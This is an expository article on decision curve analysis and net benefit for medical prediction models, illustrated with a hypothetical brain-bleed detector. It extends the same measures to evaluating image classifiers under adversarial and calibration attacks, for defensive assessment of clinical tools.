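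The maximum net benefit equals the prevalence, so net benefits are hard to compare between hospitals with different shares of bleeds. Kerr and colleagues prefer standardized net benefit, which is net benefit divided by the prevalence and has a maximum of 1. At the 5% threshold, the detector scores 0.85 and the treat-all strategy scores 0.53. According to Van Calster and colleagues, decision scientists object that prevalence is part of a tool's usefulness, since a perfect detector does less good where bleeds are rare.

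### Fixed and moving operating points

The counts TP and FP can depend on the threshold. If a model gives each scan a probability, the evaluator flags scans at or above 5% to calculate the curve's value at 5%, and the smaller set at or above 20% to calculate its value at 20%. The model's operating point (its sensitivity and specificity) therefore changes with the threshold. A tool that outputs only "bleed" or "no bleed" has one operating point, so its counts stay the same and only the weight on false alarms changes.

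Suppose another version of the detector reported probabilities. At a threshold of 5%, it flags the same scans as the yes-or-no version. At 1% it catches 99 bleeds with 400 false alarms, at 20% it catches 80 bleeds with 25 false alarms, and at 50% it catches 65 bleeds with 5 false alarms.

| Threshold (cost ratio) | Treat all | Yes-or-no detector | Detector with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (99 to 1) | 0.0909 | 0.0891 | 0.0950 |
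| 5% (19 to 1) | 0.0526 | 0.0853 | 0.0853 |
| 20% (4 to 1) | −0.1250 | 0.0675 | 0.0738 |
| 50% (1 to 1) | −0.8000 | 0.0000 | 0.0600 |

At a threshold of 1%, the yes-or-no version is harmful and the probability version is not, because a hospital can lower the probability version's cut-off to flag more scans when misses matter more. If the hospital leaves the cut-off at 5%, it loses this advantage and gets the results in the yes-or-no column, whatever probabilities the software calculates.

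In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show that each fixed operating point gives a line on a decision curve plot. Treating everyone gives one such line, with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, and treating no one gives another, with 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity. A model's best possible curve follows the highest of its lines at each threshold. Its actual curve falls below the best one where its probabilities are miscalibrated, because a doctor following the 5% rule will then flag the wrong set of patients. Millard and colleagues recommend plotting both curves, so that the gap between them shows how much recalibration alone could improve decisions.

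### The 2025 review of performance measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, by Van Calster and colleagues, assesses 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in December 2025. Van Calster and colleagues checked whether each measure is proper, meaning that no wrong model can be expected to score better than a model with the correct probabilities. They also checked whether it has a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance or assessing decisions while accounting for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements and 14 met one. The F1 score, which averages precision and sensitivity and ignores true negatives, met neither.

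Accuracy, balanced accuracy and other measures that score cases as right or wrong failed the first requirement, that a measure be proper, at most clinical thresholds. If the evaluator makes decisions at a threshold of 10%, or odds of nine to one against, but scores them by accuracy, a model can improve its score by departing from the correct probabilities. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, and balanced accuracy only when the threshold equals the prevalence.

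A simulation in the 2024 version shows how large the effect can be. Van Calster and colleagues generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, with a prevalence of 30.4%, and used a threshold of 10%. The model with the correct probabilities had an accuracy of 40.8% and a net benefit of 0.231. They then distorted it by cutting every probability below 50% to a tenth of its value and pushing the rest towards 100%. Accuracy rose to 73.7%, but net benefit fell to 0.096. After this change, only people whose true risk was at least 50% stayed above the 10% threshold. That policy is right if both errors are equally harmful, but bad if missing a case is nine times as harmful as treating someone unnecessarily, as the threshold implies. Treating everybody would have had a net benefit of about 0.227, so the more accurate model was harmful compared with treating everybody, and the correct model was only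 slightly better.

Real data showed a milder version of the same result. Among 894 women with ovarian tumors, ADNEX predicted too few cancers, so the researchers recalibrated it. At the 10% threshold, its accuracy then fell from 79.4% to 69.1%, while net benefit went from 0.443 to 0.444. The recalibrated model caught about 13 more cancers and flagged about 105 more benign tumors. These changes nearly cancel out because, at this threshold, catching one cancer counts as much as avoiding nine false positives. This is good evidence that accuracy can fall by ten points without making decisions worse, but it is no evidence that recalibration made them noticeably better, especially as the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same women.

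The review recommends four things for every report on a medical prediction model: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition. It accepts expected cost, another name for cost-weighted error, as an alternative to net benefit. It also accepts sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if researchers report both. Several of the reviewers, including Vickers, developed or promoted decision curves, so their endorsement isn't independent, but the argument about proper measures is mathematical, and anyone can check it.

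*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) makes a similar case against using F1 alone. In its cancer example, where a miss can be fatal, the most sensitive test had the highest net benefit, but a test with greater specificity had the highest F1.

### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the condition was present and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that the score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the lowest expected score. It also requires no threshold, which appeals to anyone who would rather not choose one.

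Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that relying on the Brier score can lead to choosing the wrong test. In their hypothetical example, 20% of patients have a condition that is fatal if missed but easy to cure with a mild treatment, so a risk threshold of 5% seems reasonable.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% |
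|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.4100 | 0.1689 |
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.1400 | 0.0979 |
| Treat all | 100% | 0% | 0.8000 | 0.1579 |
| Treat none | 0% | 100% | 0.2000 | 0.0000 |

The specific test has the best Brier score of the four, although it misses half of the patients with a fatal condition and is harmful at this threshold. If a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, the Brier score for a yes-or-no test is the share of wrong answers. Assel and colleagues also used the observed frequency of the condition after each result as the probability, which brought the two tests' scores closer together (0.1386 and 0.1169) but didn't change their order. Among the models that give probabilities, one that underestimated risk had a better Brier score than one that overestimated it, even though overestimating is the safer mistake here.

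The comparison is partly circular, because Assel and colleagues chose cases in which sensitivity matters most and then calculated net benefit at a threshold that reflects that priority. They acknowledge that net benefit has clinical judgment built into it. They object to using the Brier score to decide whether doctors should adopt a test, but not to using it as a general measure of prediction quality.

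Flores and colleagues trace the disagreement to the range of thresholds the Brier score covers. The score is proportional to a model's average regret over every threshold from 0 to 100%, all weighted equally. Half of that range lies above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed case, and few doctors looking for a fatal disease would use such a threshold. Their bounded-threshold Brier score averages regret over a chosen interval instead. To compute it for thresholds from 5% to 20%, the evaluator raises every prediction below 5% to 5%, lowers every prediction above 20% to 20%, and calculates the Brier score. The evaluator then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment and divides by the width of the interval. Predictions of 1% and 3% count the same, because neither leads to action at any threshold in the interval.

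When Flores and colleagues reworked the 2017 examples, the bounded score ranked the options much as net benefit at 5% did. They also tried it on breast cancer prediction, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment with the drug tamoxifen run from 1.66% to 3%. Of four models, the one tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others) but the best bounded score (0.000545 against 0.000662, or about 18% less regret). The bounded score therefore avoids averaging over absurd thresholds, but it is less convenient than the ordinary Brier score because someone has to choose the interval, as with a decision curve.

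### Cost curves and areas under the curve

Computer scientists have their own plot for the same problem, the cost curve. It shows expected cost, where lower is better, against the relative cost of the two errors. In the original version, which Drummond and Holte described in 2006, the horizontal axis also includes prevalence, which is useful if the tool will move to a hospital where bleeds are more or less common.

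The two plots differ in how they set the cut-off. A decision curve uses the threshold implied by the cost ratio, so it shows what a clinic gets by taking the model's probabilities at face value. The usual cost curve uses whichever cut-off gave the lowest expected cost on the test data, so it shows what the model could achieve with a well-chosen cut-off. In Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian data, with a missed cancer nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off was 6% before recalibration and 15% afterwards, and the expected cost was 0.355 both times. A clinic using the original model with the 10% threshold implied by that ratio would have had an expected cost of about 0.385.

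A variant called the Brier curve removes the difference by setting the cut-off as a decision curve does. Millard and colleagues prove that the same model scores best on both curves at any single threshold. The curves can lead to different conclusions only when someone compares or adds up results across thresholds.

The area under a decision curve has no clear meaning without further assumptions, although one number is easier to report than a curve. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) point out in *The continuous net benefit* that the unit of net benefit, one true positive, may not be worth the same at every threshold. For example, patients who benefit less from statins have a higher threshold for taking them. Averaging net benefit over a population means assuming that a true positive is equally valuable for every patient and that thresholds differ only because the harm of a false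 positive differs.

An evaluator could just as well use false alarms as the unit, which can reverse the result. Suppose model X is ahead by 0.002 at a threshold of 5% and model Y is ahead by 0.004 at 20%. Y has the higher total. But converting to false alarms, at 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, changes X's lead to 0.038 and Y's to 0.016, so X has the higher total. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose weighting each threshold by how much is at stake there. A decision that hardly matters at 10% would then count less than a life-or-death decision at 11%.

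The area under a Brier curve is meaningful because it equals the Brier score, but it assumes that as the threshold rises, a missed case loses exactly as much importance as a false alarm gains. Millard and colleagues find that neither this assumption nor the one behind the area under a decision curve holds in general. In prostate screening, for instance, older men have fewer years of life to lose from a missed cancer and more complications from a biopsy, but the two need not change at the same rate. For most purposes, reporting the curve over a stated range of thresholds is safer than reporting any area.

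### Sampling uncertainty

A test set with 100 bleeds gives only a rough estimate of how many the detector will miss elsewhere. Medical statisticians usually respond by reporting a confidence interval, but van Calster and colleagues argue in their guide that confidence intervals have little role in classical decision theory. Their example is a person rushing home who can take either of two buses, which average 30 and 35 minutes. The faster bus is the better choice even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

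Others report intervals routinely. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) had already described how to calculate them and how to correct for models that fit their training data too closely. Kerr and colleagues' software produces them by bootstrapping, recalculating the curve on many random resamples of the data. In their 2024 review, Van Calster and colleagues report an interval for ADNEX (0.411 to 0.475 at the 10% threshold), but add in a footnote that such intervals contradict the principles of decision analysis.

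The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Someone who has to choose today, with no further data and no loss from switching, should take the option with the higher expected net benefit. Someone deciding whether to run a larger study first needs to know how easily the answer could change, and the 2019 guide accepts intervals for that purpose. If the detector missed 10 of 100 bleeds, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. With false alarms unchanged, its net benefit at the 5% threshold would then be between 0.078 and 0.089, far above the 0.053 for treat all. At a 2% threshold, net benefit is 0.0816 for treat all and 0.0882 for the detector, but a miss rate of 17% would lower the detector's to 0.0812. More data could therefore reverse the decision at 2%, which a decision curve drawn without an interval would not show.

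### Common misreadings

Some researchers use the curve to choose the threshold. For example, they report that a model did best between 30% and 40% and advise patients to accept treatment at that level of risk. Van Calster and colleagues call this a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. A dataset of predictions and diagnoses contains no information about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Kerr and colleagues note that net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, so doctors who chose the threshold with the highest net benefit would end up with a very low one. Choosing the threshold where the model most outperforms the defaults tends to produce a high one.

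A model with a good AUC can still cause harm. Dividing every predicted probability by ten doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. The guide cites a real biopsy model that underestimated the risk of cancer and so had a lower net benefit than biopsying all the men at elevated risk.

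Different points on one decision curve do not represent results for different groups of patients. Kerr and colleagues constructed two models with almost equal net benefit in a whole population, 0.202 and 0.196 at a threshold of 40%. In the subgroup for which 40% was the right threshold, the first model's net benefit was 0.202 and the second's was 0.143. In another subgroup, with a threshold of 60%, the second model had the higher net benefit, 0.191 compared with 0.140. The population curve did not show either difference because the second model's predictions were distributed differently in each subgroup. If young and old patients warrant different thresholds, each group needs its own curve.

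## Net benefit when inputs are under attack

A decision curve drawn from ordinary scans shows whether a hospital gains by using the bleed detector when nobody tampers with the images. Net benefit under attack shows whether the hospital still gains when somebody does. To calculate it, an evaluator attacks the detector, counts the true and false positives in its new outputs, and puts those counts into the usual net benefit formula.

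At a threshold of 5%, Attack A leaves the detector with 40 caught bleeds and 90 false alarms per 1,000 scans. Attack B leaves it with 90 caught bleeds and 140 false alarms:

$$NB_A = 0.040 - \frac{0.090}{19} = 0.0353 \qquad NB_B = 0.090 - \frac{0.140}{19} = 0.0826$$

The detector's net benefit was 0.0853 before either attack, and acting on every scan gives 0.0526. Under Attack A, the detector's net benefit falls below 0.0526, so the hospital would do better to ignore it and treat every scan as a possible bleed. Under Attack B, the detector is still well worth using, although its accuracy is 85% under both attacks.

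Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a quicker way to reach the same conclusion. A model beats treat all at a threshold of 5% exactly when fewer than 5% of the cases it leaves unflagged have the condition. Before the attack, 10 of the detector's 820 unflagged scans (1.2%) show a bleed. Under Attack A, 60 of 870 do (6.9%), which is above the threshold, so the hospital should be acting on those scans too. Under Attack B, 10 of 770 do (1.3%). A hospital could run this check routinely by having radiologists re-read a random sample of unflagged scans. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about 2 bleeds normally and about 14 under Attack A.

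As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a decision curve for a model under attack. Net benefit under attack combines two standard tools, the net benefit formula from medical statistics and the worst-case search from research on adversarial examples. The figures for the bleed detector only illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence of how real detectors behave. Published results usually don't include enough information to calculate net benefit under attack. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), for instance, reports that the smallest perturbation tested cut a diagnostic model's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% on 150 images. Without separate counts of false positives and false negatives, nobody can work out whether doctors would have done better to ignore that model.

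### The worst case, scan by scan

Attacks A and B each alter 50 scans, which is an arbitrary number. To find the worst an attacker could do within a perturbation budget, suppose the detector gives each scan a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score is at least $t$. A scan with a bleed adds $1/N$ to net benefit if flagged and nothing otherwise, so the attacker wants its score as low as possible. A clear scan subtracts $\frac{1}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$ if flagged, so the attacker wants its score as high as possible.

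If the attacker perturbs each scan separately, and altering one doesn't change the score of another, the worst total is just the sum of the worst individual results. The evaluator needs the lowest score that the attacker can give each scan with a bleed and the highest score that the attacker can give each clear scan:

$$\ell_i = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(x_i + \delta) \qquad\qquad u_i = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(x_i + \delta)$$

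The worst-case net benefit is then

$$NB_{\text{worst}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\text{bleed}} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i \ge t] \;-\; \frac{t}{1-t} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\text{clear}} \mathbf{1}[u_i \ge t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The version of the detector that reports probabilities, for example, gives 90 bleeds and 90 clear scans a score of at least 5%, 80 bleeds a score of at least 20%, and 400 clear scans a score of at least 1%. Suppose the attacker can lower any score that starts below 20% to under 5%, but no higher score, and can raise any score of 1% or more to at least 5%. At a threshold of 5%, the worst attack leaves the detector flagging 80 bleeds and 400 clear scans. Net benefit drops sharply, from 0.0853 to 0.080 − 0.400/19 = 0.0589, and the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 58%, but the detector still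 has a higher net benefit than treat all.

The perturbation that gives a scan its lowest possible score is the worst one at every threshold, so a single search produces the whole worst-case decision curve. Attacks designed to reduce accuracy don't do this search, because they usually aim at a cut-off of 50%. AutoAttack, for instance, stops attacking a case once it is misclassified. It would count an attack on a scan with a bleed as successful if the score fell from 0.90 to 0.40, although a hospital with a 5% threshold would still act on that scan. It would count an attack on a clear scan as failed if the score rose from 0.01 to 0.30, although the scan would now be a false alarm at that hospital. Robust accuracy at 50% can therefore overstate or understate the harm at 5%.

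An attack can shift the scores of positive and negative cases by different amounts. *AdAUC* (2022) describes attacks on models that classify handwritten digits. In one model, the attack raised the scores of negative cases and lowered those of positive cases. In another, trained to maximize AUC, it raised the scores of negative cases but had less effect on those of positive cases. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the second pattern would do far less damage for the same number of errors.

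A larger budget can never improve the worst case, because it still allows every perturbation that a smaller budget does. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* for decisions such as choosing a treatment when an adversary can shift some of the patient's measurements. They warn that underestimating the budget makes decisions look safer than they are. Evaluators can also use the result to catch mistakes, because if measured net benefit rises with the budget, the search for the worst perturbation has failed.

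### Bounds from attacks and certificates

For a large neural network, nobody can calculate $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ exactly. An attack finds a low score for a bleed, but a better attack might find a lower one, so net benefit computed from an attack is an upper bound on the worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise notes that attacks only estimate the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs still classified correctly as the budget grows.

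A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can push a score past some limit, though the real worst score may be well short of it. Putting these limits into the formula gives a lower bound on the worst-case net benefit.

Attacks don't change the net benefit of the default strategies, because those strategies don't use the model. Treat all gives 0.0526 at the 5% threshold. If an attack pushes the detector's net benefit below 0.0526, the detector is harmful against this attacker, and a stronger attack could only confirm that. If the certificate guarantees a net benefit above 0.0526, the detector is worth using even in the worst case. If 0.0526 falls between the certified lower bound and the net benefit under attack, the evaluator needs a stronger attack or a tighter certificate to settle the question.

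*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) criticizes an earlier measure for comparing models with random guessing regardless of their intended use, and instead sets a minimum level of performance that the model has to maintain. That leaves open what the minimum should be. For a medical tool, the performance of the better of the two default strategies is a good choice, because patients would be better off without a tool that does worse.

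Comparing the two bounds can also reveal errors. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a valid counterexample inside a certified radius contradicts the guarantee. If the attack lowers net benefit below the certified minimum, on the same scans and with the same budget, either the attack result or the certificate is wrong.

The closest published calculation to this one is for the Brier score. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) starts from certificates that put a lower and an upper limit on the model's confidence in each prediction, meaning the probability of the label it chose. It then computes the Brier score using the lower limit for every correct prediction and the upper limit for every wrong one. The result is the worst score that any perturbation within the limits could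 produce. The theorem also requires the certificate to rule out any change of label, which the net benefit formula doesn't need.

The same perturbation is worst at every threshold, so the worst-case Brier score of a yes-or-no tool averages the worst-case regret over all thresholds, just as the ordinary Brier score averages ordinary regret. An evaluator who already has the limits for each scan can instead put them into the net benefit formula and look only at the thresholds that matter.

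### Attacks on a share of the scans

Few attackers could alter every scan that passes through a hospital. If an attacker reaches a share $q$ of the scans, and picks them without regard to what they show, net benefit is a weighted average:

$$NB(q) = (1-q)\,NB_{\text{clean}} + q\,NB_{\text{attack}}$$

Setting this equal to the net benefit of the better default strategy gives the break-even share, above which the tool does more harm than good:

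$$q^* = \frac{NB_{\text{clean}} - NB_{\text{default}}}{NB_{\text{clean}} - NB_{\text{attack}}}$$

At the 5% threshold, the detector's lead over treat all is 0.0326. An attack that hid every bleed the detector would have caught would leave only the 90 false alarms, for a net benefit of −0.0047. This is 0.09 below the normal value, so the break-even share is 0.0326/0.09, or about 36%. An attack that made the detector flag every clear scan would reduce net benefit to 0.0426, and the break-even share would be about 77%. Both figures depend heavily on the threshold:

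| Threshold (cost ratio) | Lead over the better default | Break-even share, hiding caught bleeds | Break-even share, flagging clear scans | Break-even share, doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (49 to 1) | 0.0065 | 7% | 40% | 6% |
| 5% (19 to 1) | 0.0326 | 36% | 77% | 25% |
| 10% (9 to 1) | 0.0800 | 89% | 89% | 44% |
| 20% (4 to 1) | 0.0675 | 75% | 33% | 23% |

The table covers the yes-or-no version of the detector, whose outputs stay the same at every threshold. At a 2% threshold, the detector is only slightly better than treat all, so an attacker who reaches 7% of the scans can cancel its advantage. At 20%, the hospital's alternative is to flag nothing, and an attacker can make the detector worse than that by reaching fewer scans if the attack causes false alarms than if it hides bleeds.

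An attacker needs to alter fewer scans than these shares suggest. Nine out of ten altered scans in the 36% figure show no bleed, so trying to hide one there achieves nothing. An attacker who can recognize bleeds needs to hide only 33 of them per 1,000 scans to bring the detector below treat all. Doing the same with false alarms would take 621 altered scans. An attacker who can't read scans could use the detector's output and suppress every flag. The detector then does no better than treat none on the affected scans, and the break-even share is 38%, so an attacker's lack of medical knowledge hardly protects the hospital.

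The weighted average also shows when a defence is worth its side effects. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to report accuracy on unaltered data too, because a loss of accuracy there may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and errors under attack are not very harmful. Suppose a hardened detector misses 10 bleeds in normal use and 20 under Attack A, but raises 250 false alarms either way. At the 5% threshold, its net benefit is 0.0768 normally and 0.0668 under attack, compared with 0.0853 and 0.0353 for the original. The hardened version is the better choice only if Attack A is under way more than 21% of the time, and how likely that is depends on who would gain from the attack.

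### An evaluation procedure

Most of the steps are familiar to anyone who has tested a model's robust accuracy. The main differences are that the evaluator specifies the medical decision first and then runs the attack in two directions.

1. Name the decision and ask clinicians for a plausible range of thresholds, before anyone sees the results. For the bleed detector this might be 2% to 10%.
2. Freeze the detector as the hospital would use it, including its cut-off and any recalibration. A hospital that doesn't know about an attack won't adjust the settings in response.
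3. Describe the attacker: the budget, how much the attacker knows about the model, which scans the attacker can reach, and whether the attacker can tell which ones show bleeds.
4. On a test set with reliable diagnoses, compute net benefit without an attack, along with the two default strategies.
5. For each scan with a bleed, search for the lowest score within the budget, and for each clear scan, search for the highest. Continue after the label flips. Use several attacks, keep the most damaging result for each scan, and count the unaltered scan as one of the candidates.
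6. Recount the true and false positives at every threshold in the range. Plot separate curves for hiding bleeds, for raising false alarms, and for both together. If a certificate is available, add the curve that it guarantees.
7. Compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping. Keep each patient's normal and attacked scores together in every resample, and calculate an interval for the difference from the better default as well as for net benefit itself.
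8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for several budgets. Report the four counts from the confusion table at a few thresholds, and the break-even share wherever the attack makes the tool harmful.

Because the detector and treat all are evaluated on the same patients, the relevant interval is the one for the difference in their net benefit. Under Attack A, the detector's net benefit at the 5% threshold is 0.0174 lower than that of treat all, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.033 based on 1,000 scans. The detector is probably harmful under this attack, but a test set half the size would leave that in doubt. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) suggests collecting more data before changing practice when uncertainty matters this much to the decision. More scans would narrow the interval, but it would still be misleading if the attack were weak, because it accounts only for chance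 in which patients ended up in the test set.

Several budgets are necessary because results at one budget may not show how fragile some cases are. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at one budget gives no information about the cases that are easiest to attack. The same is true of net benefit, which is an average over patients. If half of the bleeds hidden at the full budget are already hidden at a tenth of it, the hospital has a more urgent problem than the full-budget figure suggests.

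### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can reverse a medical decision without changing the model's predicted label. Suppose a scan with a bleed has a score of 0.12 and the attacker pushes it down to 0.03. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the label is "no bleed" both before and after the attack, so accuracy doesn't change. But a hospital that looks at scans scoring 0.05 or higher will no longer look at this one.

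The version of the detector with probabilities shows how much damage this could do. At a cut-off of 50%, it catches 65 bleeds with 5 false alarms, and its accuracy is 96%. If an attacker can move scores any distance without crossing 50%, accuracy stays at 96%, and a robustness test that recorded only labels would detect no change. At the 5% threshold, however, the attacker can hide the 25 bleeds that scored between 5% and 50%, which reduces net benefit from 0.0853 to 0.0603. If the attacker also raises the score of every clear scan to 5% or more, net benefit falls to 0.0176, about a third of what treat all would achieve.

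*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested attacks of this kind on image classifiers, changing only the confidence and keeping the predicted label fixed. An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence, and an overconfidence attack raises it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, while a random confidence attack moves the confidence of each prediction towards a randomly chosen level. The attacker could see only the model's outputs in the main experiments, and had full access to the model in others.

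They measured the effect by expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The results for one common network, ResNet-50, on small photographs (CIFAR-100) and German traffic signs were as follows:

| Attack | Calibration error, photographs | Calibration error, traffic signs |
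|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.399 |

Accuracy stayed at 88.1% on the photographs and 97.2% on the traffic signs. The underconfidence attack on the photographs needed a median of about 43 queries to the model per image. The attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones. On the photographs, one standard detector scored an AUC of 90.1% against the usual version of the attack but 54.2% (50% is chance) against the underconfidence version.

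The overconfidence attack looks almost harmless in the table, but in a hospital it could be the most dangerous of the four. A bleed score of 0.12 means that the model is 88% confident in "no bleed". An overconfidence attack that pushes the score to 0.03 raises that confidence to 97%. This barely changes the calibration error when the model is usually right, because a confident model that is right 97% of the time is well calibrated on average. With the same network on a third dataset, the overconfidence attack reduced the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.028. An underconfidence attack on a clear scan can produce a false alarm at a 5% threshold, which is less harmful than a missed bleed. Obadinma and colleagues deliberately left downstream decisions out of their measurements, so their ranking of the attacks doesn't show which would do the most harm to patients.

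In another of their experiments, ResNet-50 started with about 90% confidence on the photographs. Lowering that confidence by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it by ten points took 36.5. If medical models behave the same way, it would be easier to cause false alarms at a low threshold than to hide bleeds, which is some comfort. That is a big assumption, since none of the images were medical.

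Some defences worked better than others. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a model, rescales all its outputs by one constant. On the photographs, it reduced ResNet-50's calibration error without an attack to 0.034, but under the maximum miscalibration attack the error was 0.643, no better than with no defence. Adversarial training reduced the error under attack to 0.431, but accuracy fell to 79.0%. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, reduced the error most, to 0.218. It assumes that the model is usually right and that low confidence is a sign of tampering, so it raises low confidence scores.

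For a bleed detector, that assumption could backfire. If an unattacked scan scores 0.12, the detector's confidence in "no bleed" is fairly low, and a defence that raises that confidence could push the score below 5%. Anyone testing such a defence for medical use should check net benefit at the clinic's threshold with the defence switched on, both with and without an attack.

Emde and colleagues obtained similar results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by at most 2/255, raised a network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any labels. An adversarially trained version started with a higher error, 9.0%, but the attack raised it only to 13.5%. They also describe a different motive for such an attack. A lender that monitors the calibration of its credit model may take the model out of service when calibration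 deteriorates, so an attacker could disrupt the business just by making calibration worse.

Follow-up work has begun to look for guarantees in medicine. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis et al., 2026) calculates a limit on how badly calibrated a model can become under attack and tests it on 11 medical image datasets. The limit is the sum of the calibration error on normal images, an allowance for small samples, and an allowance for how fast confidence changes as the image changes. *CalCErt* approximates the last term from the gradient at the original image, so the limit isn't a strict guarantee. With vision transformers, the true error stayed within the limit for 90% to 99% of confidence groups on the eight datasets where the test images resembled the calibration images, and less often on the other three.

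The limits are also loose. For the smallest transformer, they were off by an average of 0.32 to 0.45, when calibration error can be at most 1. If a limit allows probabilities to be wrong by 30 points, a hospital can't use it to judge whether a score of 3% is safely below its threshold. Fillioux and colleagues present the method as a first step, and its limits would need to be much tighter to support decisions at low thresholds.

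### Acting on probabilities that may be wrong

A hospital that suspects its scores are off could change its cut-off. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive the cut-off that minimizes the largest possible regret when all one knows is that the probabilities may be wrong by up to some amount $\alpha$. The harms of the two kinds of error still determine the true risk $t$ at which action becomes worthwhile, but the cut-off on the predicted risk, normally also $t$, can be different.

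At a low threshold, the answer depends on the fact that a risk can't be less than zero. Take a true threshold of 5% and predictions that may be off by 8 percentage points. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% could have a true risk anywhere from 0% to 12%. Acting could be a mistake by at most 5 points (if the true risk is 0%), but failing to act could be a mistake by 7 points (if it is 12%). It is therefore safer to act. At a predicted risk of 2%, the true risk could be at most 10%, and the two possible mistakes are the same size, so 2% is the best cut-off. In general, for low thresholds,

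$$\text{best cut-off} = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } \alpha \le t \\ 2t - \alpha & \text{if } t < \alpha < 2t \\ 0 & \text{if } \alpha \ge 2t \end{cases}$$

For a hospital with a 5% threshold, the cut-off falls to 0, which means acting on everyone, once the scores may be wrong by 10 points. The cut-off falls even faster if the hospital knows a limit only for the average error. An average error of 5.2 points is enough to lower it from 5% to about 1.2%.

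Rothblum and Yona tried the method on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicts death within six months. The model was noticeably less well calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen before or on arrival at the hospital, and at some thresholds they would have been better off under a default strategy. Allowing for an average error of 20 points effectively eliminated this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data and was well calibrated, allowing for such a large error made decisions worse.

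That study had no attacker, but its theory applies whatever the reason for the errors. Under the theory, if an attack shifted scores by 40 or 50 points, as some of the calibration attacks did on photographs, a hospital with a 5% threshold should switch to "treat all" and stop using the detector. For smaller shifts, the hospital could lower its cut-off, but this would reduce net benefit on every day without an attack. Flagging scans from 1% instead of 5% would catch 9 more bleeds and raise 310 more false alarms per 1,000 scans. If one missed bleed counts as much as 19 false alarms, net benefit falls from 0.0853 to 0.0779. The lower cut-off would also make false alarms easier to cause, since the attacker would need to raise a clear scan's score only to 1%.

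Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose the calibration decision loss, a measure of calibration that directly reflects decisions. It is the most that someone who trusts the predictions and acts on them could have gained by consistently swapping each action for another in hindsight, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) explains that the comparison is with a calibrated version of the same predictor, so the measure isolates the loss from trusting miscalibrated numbers. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that a low value guarantees low regret in every such decision, which is reassuring for a company that sells one detector to many hospitals. A high value is less informative because it may come from a decision that no hospital faces, whereas a decision curve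 under attack covers only the thresholds that clinicians have chosen.

### Shared capacity and apparent prevalence

The worst-case formula counts each scan separately, as if each one had its own radiologist. In practice, radiologists have limited time, so a false alarm on one patient can delay the diagnosis of another. Suppose the radiologists can review 180 flagged scans per 1,000, the number the detector normally flags, and take them in random order. Attack B raises the number of flagged scans to 230, so 50 go unread, and on average about 20 of those show a bleed. Net benefit falls to 0.0647. The loss is 0.0206, nearly eight times the 0.0026 that the formula gives for Attack B.

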